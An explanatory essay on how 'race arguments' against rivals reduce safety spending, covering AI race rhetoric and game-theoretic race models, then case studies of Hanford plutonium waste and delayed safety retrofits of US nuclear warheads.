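# Race arguments and safety spending: nuclear weapons, spaceflight, biodefense and AI

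## What the argument claims and how its effect on safety spending can be traced

Countries and companies competing to build a powerful technology often consider their rivals when deciding how much to spend on making it safe. On September 15, 2026, a few days after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, US House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium on AI "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). In the same remarks he supported independent auditors and more transparency from developers, so he was citing competition with China as a reason to avoid delay, not to reject all safety measures.

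This is a race argument: the claim that a rival's progress justifies spending less money, time or performance on safety. Officials used it in the nuclear and space programs of the Cold War, and politicians and executives now use it about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- The rival is close.
- Losing to the rival would be grave.
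- Safety slows us down.
- So safety must wait.

People seldom state the whole argument. Two days before Johnson spoke, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He mentioned the rival and the stakes but not the premise that guardrails slow development, which is the premise most open to dispute.

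The argument is persuasive partly because defeat by a rival looks immediate, while the danger from an unsafe system lies in the future. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses this contrast in its account of the AI arms race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

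### What an organization gives up for safety

Safety spending here means anything an organization gives up to prevent accidents and unintended harm, including money, staff, time and performance. Engineers may test a reactor valve or a language model instead of building the next one, a launch may wait for an inspection, and a missile may lose range because its warhead carries a safer but heavier explosive.

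A safety budget will show the money and some of the staff used for safety, but not a six-month delay or lost range. This matters because time may be the largest sacrifice. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled three AI labs during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into making models more capable and 5 percent into safety, and they get through the period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If every lab raises its safety share to 25 percent, the chance falls to 53.6 percent. If all the labs instead keep the 5 percent share and slow down together, so that the period lasts 69 months, the chance falls to 4.1 percent.

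The gap is that wide because, in the model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns. Quadrupling the safety share therefore makes learning only 1.5 times as fast, while a year of waiting cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. These are assumptions, and the 75 percent starting point comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Gan uses as an illustration. Better returns on safety research would narrow the gap. Still, anyone who judged those labs by their safety budgets alone would miss most of what they could have given up.

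Time counts as safety spending only if someone uses it for safety work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By September 2026 he believed that developers could greatly reduce the risk if they spent even an extra year or two on alignment (getting models to do what their makers intend).

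### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the argument a simple mathematical form. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first and wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

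Take two teams with capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and let both begin at a safety level of 0.9.

| Step | First team (capability 0.6) | Second team (capability 0.5) | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | safety 0.9, score −0.3 | safety 0.9, score −0.4 | First | 10% |
| Second team cuts safety | safety 0.9, score −0.3 | safety 0.7, score −0.2 | Second | 30% |
| First team responds | safety 0.75, score −0.15 | safety 0.7, score −0.2 | First | 25% |
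| Second team cuts again | safety 0.75, score −0.15 | safety 0.6, score −0.1 | Second | 40% |

How far each team cuts safety depends on how much it minds losing, which is called enmity, *e*, in the model. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if the other team's AI works. A team therefore does not care who wins when enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

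Suppose the leading team has a safety level of *s* and a capability lead of Δ. To overtake it, the second team must lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is also roughly its expected payoff from winning. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader must lower its safety to Δ/*e* to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 80 percent. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

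That calculation assumes that each team knows how capable the other is. Armstrong and colleagues also looked at teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and found that ignorance is safer. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster without information and 67 percent when everything is public. With five teams and no information, the chance is 80 percent. The danger is lower when skill counts for more than risk-taking. If capabilities range up to 2 while the most a team can gain by skimping on safety stays the same, two teams without information take no risks, and the chance of disaster with public information drops to about 42 percent.

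The teams in this model choose once, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) two firms can change their speed at any moment. In their game, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. In a middle range the firms may race or hold back, and when the danger is high enough, racing stops being an equilibrium. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the disaster would be, which is nearly the opposite result. The disaster enters every player's payoff in the same way there, so it doesn't affect the decision to wait or deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a leader that pauses reduces its own danger. Which model is closer to reality probably depends on whether the people in charge think their own restraint would make them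 any safer.

Evidence on how people actually behave is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose each round between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more. Unsafe choices added to a player's own risk of a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. The best predictor of a player's choice was whether the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, and raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference.

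Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result is less certain because it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Both patterns come from exploratory analysis of 338 participants, after the preregistered hypotheses had failed. Setbacks also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a reactor accident can harm others. The experiment makes the psychology of the race argument plausible but can't show much more than that.

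### The assumption that safety costs speed

All of this work assumes that safety costs speed. The assumption appears as the minus sign in *c* − *s* in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, and as the extra half step in the experiment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the lost speed an "alignment tax". Even in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a two-country model in which self-interest can favor a moratorium, a racing country gains speed by accepting a lower safety level.

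If safety spending sped a team up instead of slowing it down, the second team in the worked example would gain nothing by cutting it. Parrack (2026) suggests in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that something like this may now be true of AI. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided them. The experience of one company over a few months doesn't show how it would have fared with more care, but accidents do take time, which the model leaves out. The American nuclear submarine fleet, which invested heavily in safety without losing its race, is a historical reason to doubt the model's assumption that safety spending slows a team down.

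Safety measures may also slow AI development only very slightly. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent, against a roughly tenfold American lead in computing power. This is one writer's rough estimate, and it would not cover a long unilateral pause. If it is roughly right, the race argument is correct that safety measures slow development, but the effect is too small to support its conclusion.

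### The case for the argument

Losing to a hostile power can still be the larger danger, and a person who believes that has good reason to accept some extra risk of an accident. Amodei wants AI development to slow down, but he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His company, Anthropic, also holds that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it. On this view, a careful country that comes second has not made the world safe, because safety depends on the winner's system, which was built to the winner's standards. In the model, too, the loser's precautions have no effect on the chance of disaster.

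A secure lead can also give the leader time for safety work, so a rival can limit safety spending without ruling it out. In the public-information version of the model, the leader's safety rises in direct proportion to its lead. Parrack's practical example is that the United States, with about nine times China's AI computing power, could set its research spending at, say, twice China's and put the rest into safety and security. *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (The News International, 2026) paraphrases Amodei's September position as being that the United States can slow down only to the extent that China does not catch up.

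The argument is weaker where it treats defeat as equal to catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes this simplification in its model but concedes that it is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this preference means an enmity below 1, which gives states less reason to skimp on safety. However, a state deciding whether to race at all may find racing somewhat more tempting if it could survive losing, particularly if it thinks the risk from AI itself is low.

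The case for racing usually takes the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and makes the rival more likely to race too. A lead gained by racing may then be too short to use for anything.

### How to judge a case

Johnson's and Trump's remarks show that people make the race argument, but not that it changed anyone's safety spending. Showing such an effect requires evidence that an organization gave up some safety, for example by refusing a budget request, skipping a test or postponing a retrofit, and evidence of why it did so. The argument can affect spending even if the rival isn't ahead, because decision-makers can act on a mistaken belief.

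The evidence about motive falls into three grades. *Stated influence* means that a decision-maker cited the rival on record, such as in a memo or testimony, as the reason for less safety. *Implied influence* means that safety lost out to a priority that arose from the rival threat, such as a production quota or a launch date, but nobody cited the rival on record as the reason. Everything else counts as *no evidence*.

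The first two can be hard to tell apart. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). "Won" suggests a contest, but the sentence names no rival. If an agency had cut its safety testing the next day and cited only that sentence, the case would count as implied influence.

Even a stated reason may be a pretext. "The Soviets are ahead" sounds better in a hearing than "we did not want to pay for it". Each case therefore needs a check against other causes:

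- Thrift: the organization would have refused the money with or without a rival.
- Secrecy: the people who could have paid for a repair never heard about the hazard. This one is awkward, because fear of a rival is often why the secrecy existed.
- Contractor incentives: a company earned its fee for output or for meeting a date, and safety threatened both.
- Reluctance to admit a fault: a repair would have conceded that the thing had been dangerous all along.

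AI companies also race against commercial rivals, so a company that cites China may be worried mostly about a domestic competitor. Gan's model includes no foreign power. Its labs race because each wants the commercial prize and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan removes these two forces in both possible orders. Averaged over the two orders, the contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing in the 75 percent scenario, and for 44 percent in a milder scenario that starts from a 25 percent risk.

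Timing helps to separate these causes. If safety spending recovered once the rival threat eased, the race was probably keeping it low. If spending stayed low and no new rival had appeared, thrift or one of the other causes is the better explanation. The test is imperfect because accidents and new laws also change budgets. A missing document also proves little about a program that kept most of its records classified.

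## Plutonium plants in the United States, 1943–1989

The United States built its first plutonium plants to beat Germany to the atomic bomb and most of the later ones to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. The plants produced huge amounts of radioactive waste, and officials put off dealing with it for more than four decades. Cleanup may last until 2122. The race argument explains part of this neglect, but officials often had other reasons, especially cost.

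### Why plutonium production leaves liquid waste

Hanford, a desert site beside the Columbia River in Washington State, produced about two-thirds of the plutonium for American nuclear weapons. As Gephart (2010) explains in *A short history of waste management at the Hanford Site*, workers loaded short cylinders of uranium into a reactor, where some uranium atoms split and released neutrons. Others captured these neutrons and turned into plutonium. Only about one uranium atom in 4,000 became plutonium, so workers had to extract a small amount of it from a large mass of highly radioactive fuel.

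Workers let the fuel cool for some weeks, dissolved it and separated the plutonium chemically. This left an acidic liquid full of radioactive atoms. The acid would have eaten through ordinary carbon steel, and wartime shortages ruled out stainless steel. Workers therefore neutralized the liquid with large volumes of sodium hydroxide and pumped it into underground carbon-steel tanks.

### Haste against Germany

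According to the Department of Energy's *Closing the Circle on the Splitting of the Atom* (1996), the United States pursued the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb program, out of fear that Germany would build the bomb first. The fear later proved exaggerated, but the project moved quickly. Hanford's first reactor and first separation plant started up in late 1944, less than two years after physicists in Chicago had shown that a controlled chain reaction was possible. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later wrote that the risk of building such plants without the usual laboratory and pilot work "simply had to be accepted".

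*Closing the Circle* (Gosling and Fehner 1994), an official history of the weapons plants and their waste, describes waste as a distinctly secondary concern in these years. The chemical company Du Pont, which ran Hanford, knew it could not simply dump the most dangerous liquid into the soil or the river, so it kept the liquid in the tanks until someone could find a better solution after the war. Du Pont had little reason to plan further ahead because the government had agreed to take over all the waste.

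Worker protection received more support than waste treatment. The Manhattan Project hired specialists to monitor radiation and inspect workplaces. Its medical chief, Stafford Warren, thought the savings "amply repaid" the cost, because contamination wasted scarce materials and people. Managers were willing to pay for safety when it helped them make a bomb, and treating waste would not have done so during the war.

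Haste also shortened the time that fuel spent cooling. Fuel just out of a reactor contains iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Hanford's operators originally considered 60 to 65 days of cooling long enough, which would leave only about half a percent of the iodine. Under pressure for more plutonium, they sometimes waited 30 to 60 days, and indirect evidence suggests that in 1945 they may have waited less than three weeks. About 16 percent of the iodine remains after three weeks. The National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR*, part of a review of research into Hanford's past radiation doses, reports a wait of only a few days in the early years and attributes most of the iodine releases of 1944 to 1947 to the urgency of plutonium production.

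Gosling and Fehner quote no one who gave Germany as the reason for postponing waste treatment. The wartime waste tanks therefore count as a case of implied influence, although the link between the race with Germany and the postponement is unusually close.

### A warning in 1948

The Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over the plants in January 1947. That August it set up a Safety and Industrial Health Advisory Board, made up mostly of outside experts, to inspect them. In April 1948 the board reported that the Commission had inherited an excellent safety program but that there were signs of deterioration. Its harshest criticism concerned protection of the public, especially from waste. It warned that the current disposal methods would in the long term present "the gravest of problems".

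Much of this criticism came from Abel Wolman, a sanitary engineer at Johns Hopkins University, and his protégé Arthur Gorman. They found that the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee discharged liquid waste into a river upstream of a major water intake, and that the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico dumped waste in nearby canyons. Hanford was spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on holding tanks that they thought solved nothing. They also pointed out that the wartime shortcuts had been taken on the understanding that better controls would follow.

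The Commission and its contractors acted on the easy recommendations, and plant staff fixed some minor hazards within a day. The board's main proposal was a headquarters division of health protection to investigate waste disposal across all the sites, but the Commission never created it. Wolman did convince the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to appoint Gorman as a staff sanitary engineer, but Gorman had one assistant and little power beyond persuasion. The board had also called for immediate studies of how far waste was spreading through groundwater, rivers and air. Gosling and Fehner give no budget for these studies. A month after the board reported, representatives of the Commission's laboratories voted to let each laboratory solve its own waste problems.

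Many officials thought waste was a minor problem. Wolman later recalled that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war and now chaired the Commission's main advisory committee, was "one of the major obstacles" to better practice because he considered waste unimportant. Another member of that committee said the problem was overemphasized. Nuclear and chemical engineers were content to dilute weaker waste and store the rest in tanks, while sanitary engineers wanted treatment, uniform standards and a safe method of final disposal.

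In Gosling and Fehner's account of these decisions, nobody cites Soviet progress as a reason to spend less on waste. The Soviet Union had not yet tested a bomb when the Commission passed over the board's proposals in 1948. But the Soviet threat did shape the Commission's priorities. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission as tensions with the Soviet Union were growing, under a law that emphasized weapons production and secrecy. Between 1947 and 1952, the Commission began work on five more reactors at Hanford and five at Savannah River, a new site in South Carolina. This influence is also implied, but it is weaker than in the wartime case because many of the officials who neglected waste believed it was under control.

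Around 1950 officials put the total investment in waste facilities at $100 million and the yearly operating cost at $3 million to $5 million, which they considered relatively high. Gosling and Fehner give no production budget for the same year, and similar gaps elsewhere in the official histories make it impossible to calculate what share of spending went to waste or safety.

| Period | Waste and safety spending | Spending on the weapons program |
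|---|---|---|
| Second World War | No separate figure | $2.2 billion for the whole Manhattan Project |
| About 1950 | $100 million invested in waste facilities, plus $3–5 million a year to run them | No matching figure |
| 1985 | $40 million a year for environment, safety and health, with a planned rise to $100 million | No matching figure |
| Fiscal year 1987 | $383 million for environmental work in the weapons office | No matching figure |
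| Fiscal year 1988 | $472 million for the same work | No matching figure |
| Fiscal year 1989 | $574 million requested for the same work | No matching figure |
| 1940s to 1996 | No total | About $300 billion for research, production and testing, in 1995 dollars |

### Cost as the stated reason

In 1955 the Commission hired a National Academy of Sciences committee to advise it on the geology of waste disposal. The committee told the Commission's chairman in June 1960 that none of the sites producing the more dangerous kinds of waste had suitable geology for disposing of it, and urged the Commission to set up separate disposal sites. Waste officials refused because of the high cost and the difficulty of moving millions of gallons of liquid.

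M. King Hubbert, a member of the committee, later said that it had repeatedly protested the handling of weaker waste and that "invariably the defense offered was that any other method would be more costly". In 1966 the committee submitted a critical report, which Glenn Seaborg, by then the Commission's chairman, called "unfavorable in an uninformed way". The Commission dissolved the committee within a year.

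These officials said they refused safety spending to save money. Money for waste may have been scarce partly because weapons were funded first, but that doesn't explain how the Commission divided its efforts on waste. By the mid-1960s the weapons program had about 65 million gallons of high-level waste, the most radioactive kind, while commercial nuclear power produced none before 1966. The Commission still gave priority to finding a permanent disposal site for the commercial waste.

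### Leaks, releases and fires

Hanford's single-walled tanks were expected to last about 20 years. In 1959 the site's manager told a congressional committee that operators had never detected a leak, but Gephart dates the first confirmed leak to the same year. Of the 149 single-walled tanks, 67 are known or suspected to have leaked, losing as much as 5,700 cubic meters in total. One tank lost 115,000 gallons in 1973. Workers found evidence of that leak on April 20, but the responsible supervisors did not learn of it until June 8.

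Between 1946 and 1958, operators also deliberately discharged nearly 500,000 cubic meters of treated and untreated tank waste into the soil, more than 80 times the estimated volume of the leaks.

Hanford also released radioactive gases and particles into the air. The *HTDS Guide*, the CDC's guide to its study of thyroid disease near the site, attributes the major releases of 1944 to 1957 mainly to rising production and a lack of filters. About 94 percent of the iodine from the separation plants escaped between 1944 and 1949, before the first two plants had filters on their stacks. The Washington Post reported in 1989 that one release in 1949 was a deliberate experiment, apparently on the Air Force's instructions. It also cited the Atomic Energy Commission's judgment that "nothing was to be gained by informing the public about the releases".

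The harm to health is uncertain. The thyroid study, published in 2002, found no association between Hanford's iodine and thyroid disease, but the researchers cautioned that an effect could have been too small for them to detect.

At Rocky Flats, near Denver, workers made the plutonium "triggers" for warheads. A fire there in May 1969 caused $45 million in damage. Monitoring after the fire revealed contamination from a 1957 fire, whose effects had not previously come to public attention. Over the following months, the Commission reluctantly acknowledged that plutonium had spread beyond the plant.

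### The shutdowns of the late 1980s

By the late 1980s safety problems were stopping production. The Department of Energy, which had run the plants since 1977, tried to restart a reactor at Savannah River in August 1988 and had unexpected power surges. Later studies found that the incident had posed no significant safety risk, but the department's safety officials strongly criticized how the site operated. By January 1989 none of the department's reactors was making tritium, a form of hydrogen that warheads need and that gradually decays.

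FBI agents raided Rocky Flats in June 1989 as part of a criminal investigation. Rockwell International, the contractor that ran the plant, later pleaded guilty to ten environmental charges and agreed to pay an $18.5 million fine. Rockwell argued that it could not obey environmental laws and still produce as much as the Department of Energy ordered. This is unusually direct testimony that production displaced safety, but Rockwell had an obvious interest in blaming its customer, and it cited the department's orders rather than competition with the Soviet Union.

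Contractors also had a financial reason to put production first. Typically, only about 20 percent of their performance fees depended on environment, safety and health. James Watkins, a retired admiral who became energy secretary in 1989, promised to raise that share to at least 51 percent. He blamed the neglect of these areas on a 35-year-old culture with a "heavy emphasis on achieving production goals" and on the secrecy surrounding it.

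Watkins also thought that neglect had endangered production. He said the department had refused even slight concessions to environmental protection at Rocky Flats, and as a result "we nearly shut down the nation's nuclear deterrent". That November he suspended plutonium work at the plant, and it never resumed. This counts against the premise that safety slows a program down over the long run. But the stoppages came more than 40 years after the first shortcuts, so they don't show that the wartime builders lost time by taking them.

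### The cleanup bill

Estimates of the cleanup cost rose as soon as officials began to study it closely. In June 1987 a senior Energy Department official told senators that a full cleanup might cost $2 billion to $12 billion. A year later a department study gave an expected cost of $66 billion and a high estimate of $110 billion.

*DOE's Management and Oversight of the Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1990), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, put the cost of fixing the weapons complex's problems at up to $155 billion. It criticized the Department of Energy (DOE) for emphasizing production over safety, for inadequate oversight and for a shortage of technically qualified staff. *Complex Cleanup* (1991), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, found evidence of contamination at most, if not all, of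 the weapons sites. Serious efforts to understand the contamination had begun only in the previous few years. The department then planned to spend more than $30 billion over five years, but most observers expected that money to pay only for finding out how bad the problem was.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (March 2026), the federal government's total environmental liability, the estimated cost of future cleanup, was $666 billion in fiscal year 2024, up from $212 billion in 1997. The Energy Department's share was $544.5 billion.

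| Date | Source of estimate | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1987 | Energy Department | $2–12 billion | Rough figure for a full cleanup |
| July 1988 | Energy Department | $66–110 billion | Cleanup and legal compliance at 17 sites |
| July 1988 | GAO | $100–130 billion | Cleanup of the weapons complex |
| March 1990 | GAO | Up to $155 billion | Contamination, waste disposal and aging plants |
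| Fiscal year 2024 | Energy Department liability, reported by GAO | $544.5 billion | Future cleanup at weapons and nuclear research sites |

The estimates differ in scope and don't adjust for inflation, so they exaggerate the growth in cost. Even so, the department's current liability is only a little less than what the United States had spent on nuclear weapons research, production and testing by 1996. That spending was $300 billion, or roughly $600 billion in 2024 dollars.

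### How much of the bill came from the race

The estimates don't divide the cost by cause, but Hanford's production figures show that the race with Germany can explain only part of it. The two separation plants that operated during the war handled 8 percent of the fuel Hanford processed, and that includes some postwar fuel, because at least one of them ran until 1956. Their share of the waste may be larger because the early process was less efficient. The other 92 percent of the fuel went through plants that opened in the 1950s. Hanford also kept building carbon-steel tanks until 1986, long after the shortage of stainless steel had ended, although those built from 1968 onward had a second wall.

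The race with the Soviet Union explains why the United States made so much plutonium, and even a careful program of that size would have left a great deal of expensive waste. It is less clear whether the race also explains the neglect, because it did not prevent every improvement in safety. By the late 1950s and early 1960s, Hanford was letting its fuel cool for an average of 200 to 250 days, even though the Cold War was intense and most of its reactors were running at once.

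Limited knowledge accounts for some of the damage. Gosling and Fehner judge that the Atomic Energy Commission handled hazardous chemicals no worse than most large American companies, which were not competing with the Soviet Union. They also think the Commission's confidence about radioactive waste was perhaps justified through the late 1950s, since most outside experts shared it. Limited knowledge is a much weaker excuse after the National Academy committee's warning in 1960.

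Secrecy hid the problem from people who might have insisted on repairs. The Manhattan Project set its own health standards without state or local review, and according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Environmental Studies*, the government did not reveal the facts about Hanford's releases until 1986. Rivalry with Germany and the Soviet Union originally motivated the secrecy, so the race is partly to blame. But the Energy Department also used secrecy to resist regulation even where it could not show that a secret was at risk. In 1984 a federal judge ordered it to comply with a hazardous waste law at an Oak Ridge weapons plant because it had failed to prove that compliance would disclose classified information. Until 1987, the department continued to claim an exemption for waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous.

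Self-regulation made it easier to ignore safety problems. In 1985 James Kane, a former Energy Department official who reviewed the department at the energy secretary's request, called its environment, safety and health work a "disgrace" and warned that managers might not know if something was unsafe. Two years later a National Research Council committee described the reactor contractors as largely self-regulated. Commercial nuclear plants, which had an outside regulator, had tightened their safety procedures after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In 1988 Congress gave the weapons plants some independent oversight by creating a safety board that did not answer to the people responsible for the schedule. The board could make recommendations but could not force the department to act.

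The timing of safety spending also suggests that the race was not the main reason it stayed low. Relations with the Soviet Union improved in the early 1970s, yet the Atomic Energy Commission postponed permanent disposal of its weapons waste indefinitely. The arms race did matter under President Ronald Reagan. Gosling and Fehner describe the weapons office of the early 1980s as preoccupied with the arms buildup and devoting little time or energy to environmental problems, which again implies that the race influenced safety work. But spending began to rise in the second half of the decade, before the Cold War ended. The pressure came from courts, state governments and Congress, and from the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986.

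Costs have continued to grow without an arms race on the old scale, partly because of how the department manages the cleanup. GAO estimates that the department could save up to $210 billion by mixing Hanford's remaining low-activity waste into grout, a cement-like material. The cleanup has also suffered from postponed repairs. A second GAO report titled *Nuclear Waste Cleanup*, published in May 2026, found that many of the buildings and systems used for the work were 50 to 70 years old and that the department's cleanup office had a repair backlog of more than $1.5 billion.

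## Safety upgrades to American nuclear warheads, 1974–1990

The plutonium from Hanford and Savannah River went into warheads that American crews kept loaded on bombers and missiles for use at short notice. By 1973 engineers knew how to make an accident with these warheads much less dangerous, but the government did not begin modifying the older ones until 1984. In early 1990 nearly half of the country's nuclear weapons still lacked modern protection against an accidental nuclear explosion. The arms race explains much of this delay, because officials put new weapons ahead of repairs to old ones. But the first people to reject the repairs gave reasons that had little to do with the Soviet Union.

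### Two hazards and two remedies

In most warheads, a shell of ordinary high explosive surrounds a plutonium core, or pit. Detonators fire the shell at several points at almost the same time, which crushes the pit and starts the nuclear explosion. In the worst accident, a fire, crash or lightning strike would send stray current to the detonators and the weapon would go off as designed. In a more likely accident, heat or impact would set off the explosive at a single point. This should not cause a nuclear explosion, but it would turn the plutonium into fine particles that people downwind could inhale.

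In the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), three physicists led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University estimated that if the explosive in a typical warhead detonated, it could contaminate about 100 square kilometers and cost more than half a billion dollars to clean up. If the warhead burned without detonating, it would contaminate only about one square kilometer, and most of the particles would be too large to inhale.

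B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. In both crashes the weapons' conventional explosive detonated and spread plutonium. *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, von Hippel's introduction to the debate over warhead safety and a ban on nuclear tests, describes these as the only accidents with American warheads that caused widespread plutonium contamination. Both happened in thinly populated places. After Thule the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air, but it still kept some loaded on the ground, ready to take off.

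Also in 1968, the Pentagon set numerical safety standards. The chance that a warhead would detonate prematurely in an accident was to be no more than one in a million. The same limit applied to the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT if the explosive went off at one point.

Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the electrical and mechanical parts of American warheads, developed a system in 1972 to meet the first standard. It encloses the parts that fire the weapon in a barrier that keeps out electricity. Power can enter only through two switches, known as strong links. One closes when it receives a specific code from the operator, and the other when it senses the motion of a real flight to the target. Tests suggested that stray energy would get past a single strong link in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two links fail independently, the chance that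 both let energy through in an accident is less than one in a million.

A severe fire might eventually destroy the strong links too, so the system also has a weak link. This is a component, such as a capacitor, that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links. The fire therefore disables the weapon before it destroys the strong links.

The way to prevent accidents from scattering plutonium was to use insensitive high explosive, which is very hard to set off unintentionally. The Drell panel reported that conventional explosive could detonate after an impact at about 100 miles per hour, whereas the insensitive kind needed at least 1,200. A thousandth of an ounce of another explosive could set off the conventional kind, but the insensitive kind needed more than four ounces. Insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound,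 so a warhead needs more of it and becomes larger and heavier.

Engineers could add the electrical system to an existing weapon more easily than they could change its explosive. The Drell panel called the electrical system relatively simple and inexpensive, and adding it required no nuclear tests. Changing the explosive meant redesigning the nuclear part of the warhead. Cost and technical difficulty are therefore better excuses for the delay in changing the explosive than for the delay in adding the electrical system.

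### The Fowler letter

*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001) gives the most detailed account of the delay. William Stevens managed nuclear safety work at Sandia and took part in many of these disputes, so his history is well informed but reflects one side. He often worked for Robert Peurifoy, the history's central figure, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973.

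By the end of that year Peurifoy had concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious safety risk. Engineers had designed the older weapons before they understood how unpredictably electrical parts can behave in a severe fire or crash. He proposed a retrofit, adding a safety feature to four older types of bomb already in service. His superior, Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler, agreed and arranged a briefing for the laboratory's top managers in February 1974.

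Their reactions reportedly ranged from indifference to outright opposition. Two other vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, led the opposition and won the argument. They said that recommending a retrofit would suggest that Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones anyway, and that a retrofit would waste resources that could go to challenging research.

None of these objections mentions the Soviet Union. The first comes from reluctance to admit a fault, and the third is about which work a laboratory would rather do. Only the second is connected to the arms race, because it assumed a steady supply of new weapons. Stevens writes that staff at Sandia expected each bomb or warhead to have a successor and treated the delivery dates in the government's production schedule as absolute. To his knowledge, the laboratory never missed one.

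Fowler and Peurifoy next went to Washington, where in April they briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the civilian agency's weapons program. He did not commit himself. To put their concerns on the record, Fowler sent Graves a letter on November 15, 1974, proposing a ten-year program to make the aircraft-delivered stockpile safer. The government would retire or retrofit seven types of weapon and replace four others with new weapons it already planned to build.

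Fowler also proposed precautions that needed no new hardware. Until the weapons were safer, he wanted the secretary of defense to know the risk of keeping them on aircraft at high readiness, and the government to limit this practice to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". He was asking officials to give up some readiness for safety and to decide explicitly when the Soviet threat justified the risk.

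### Studies, then a shortage of money

According to Stevens, officials mostly responded by delaying and demanding more studies. When Graves and Donald Cotter, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, visited Sandia, engineers showed them weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing. Both men reportedly became angry. The exhibit became a standard part of Sandia's case, and by 1990 some 5,000 people had seen a version of the briefing.

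The demand for studies had some justification, since Fowler was questioning weapons that the military considered safe enough. In May 1975 the Pentagon and the civilian agency agreed to examine the whole stockpile together. Stevens praises the technical quality of the studies, which compared every weapon against a common definition of modern safety and ranked its possible accidents by severity and likelihood. The studies were finished by 1977.

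That autumn Richard Brodie, a retired Air Force officer who had joined Sandia, used the results to draw up a schedule of retirements, retrofits and replacements. He checked it against the planned capacity of the laboratories and factories and found that they could do the work. Officials therefore could not blame a lack of capacity if they chose not to schedule the upgrades.

The proposal, which became the Stockpile Improvement Program, reached the Pentagon in September 1978. By March 1979 the Pentagon had endorsed the goal in principle but preferred to replace old weapons rather than repair them. It would consider retrofits only if they did not interfere with producing new weapons. It accepted two of the proposed retrofits, asked for more study of ten weapon systems and recommended leaving out 17 others.

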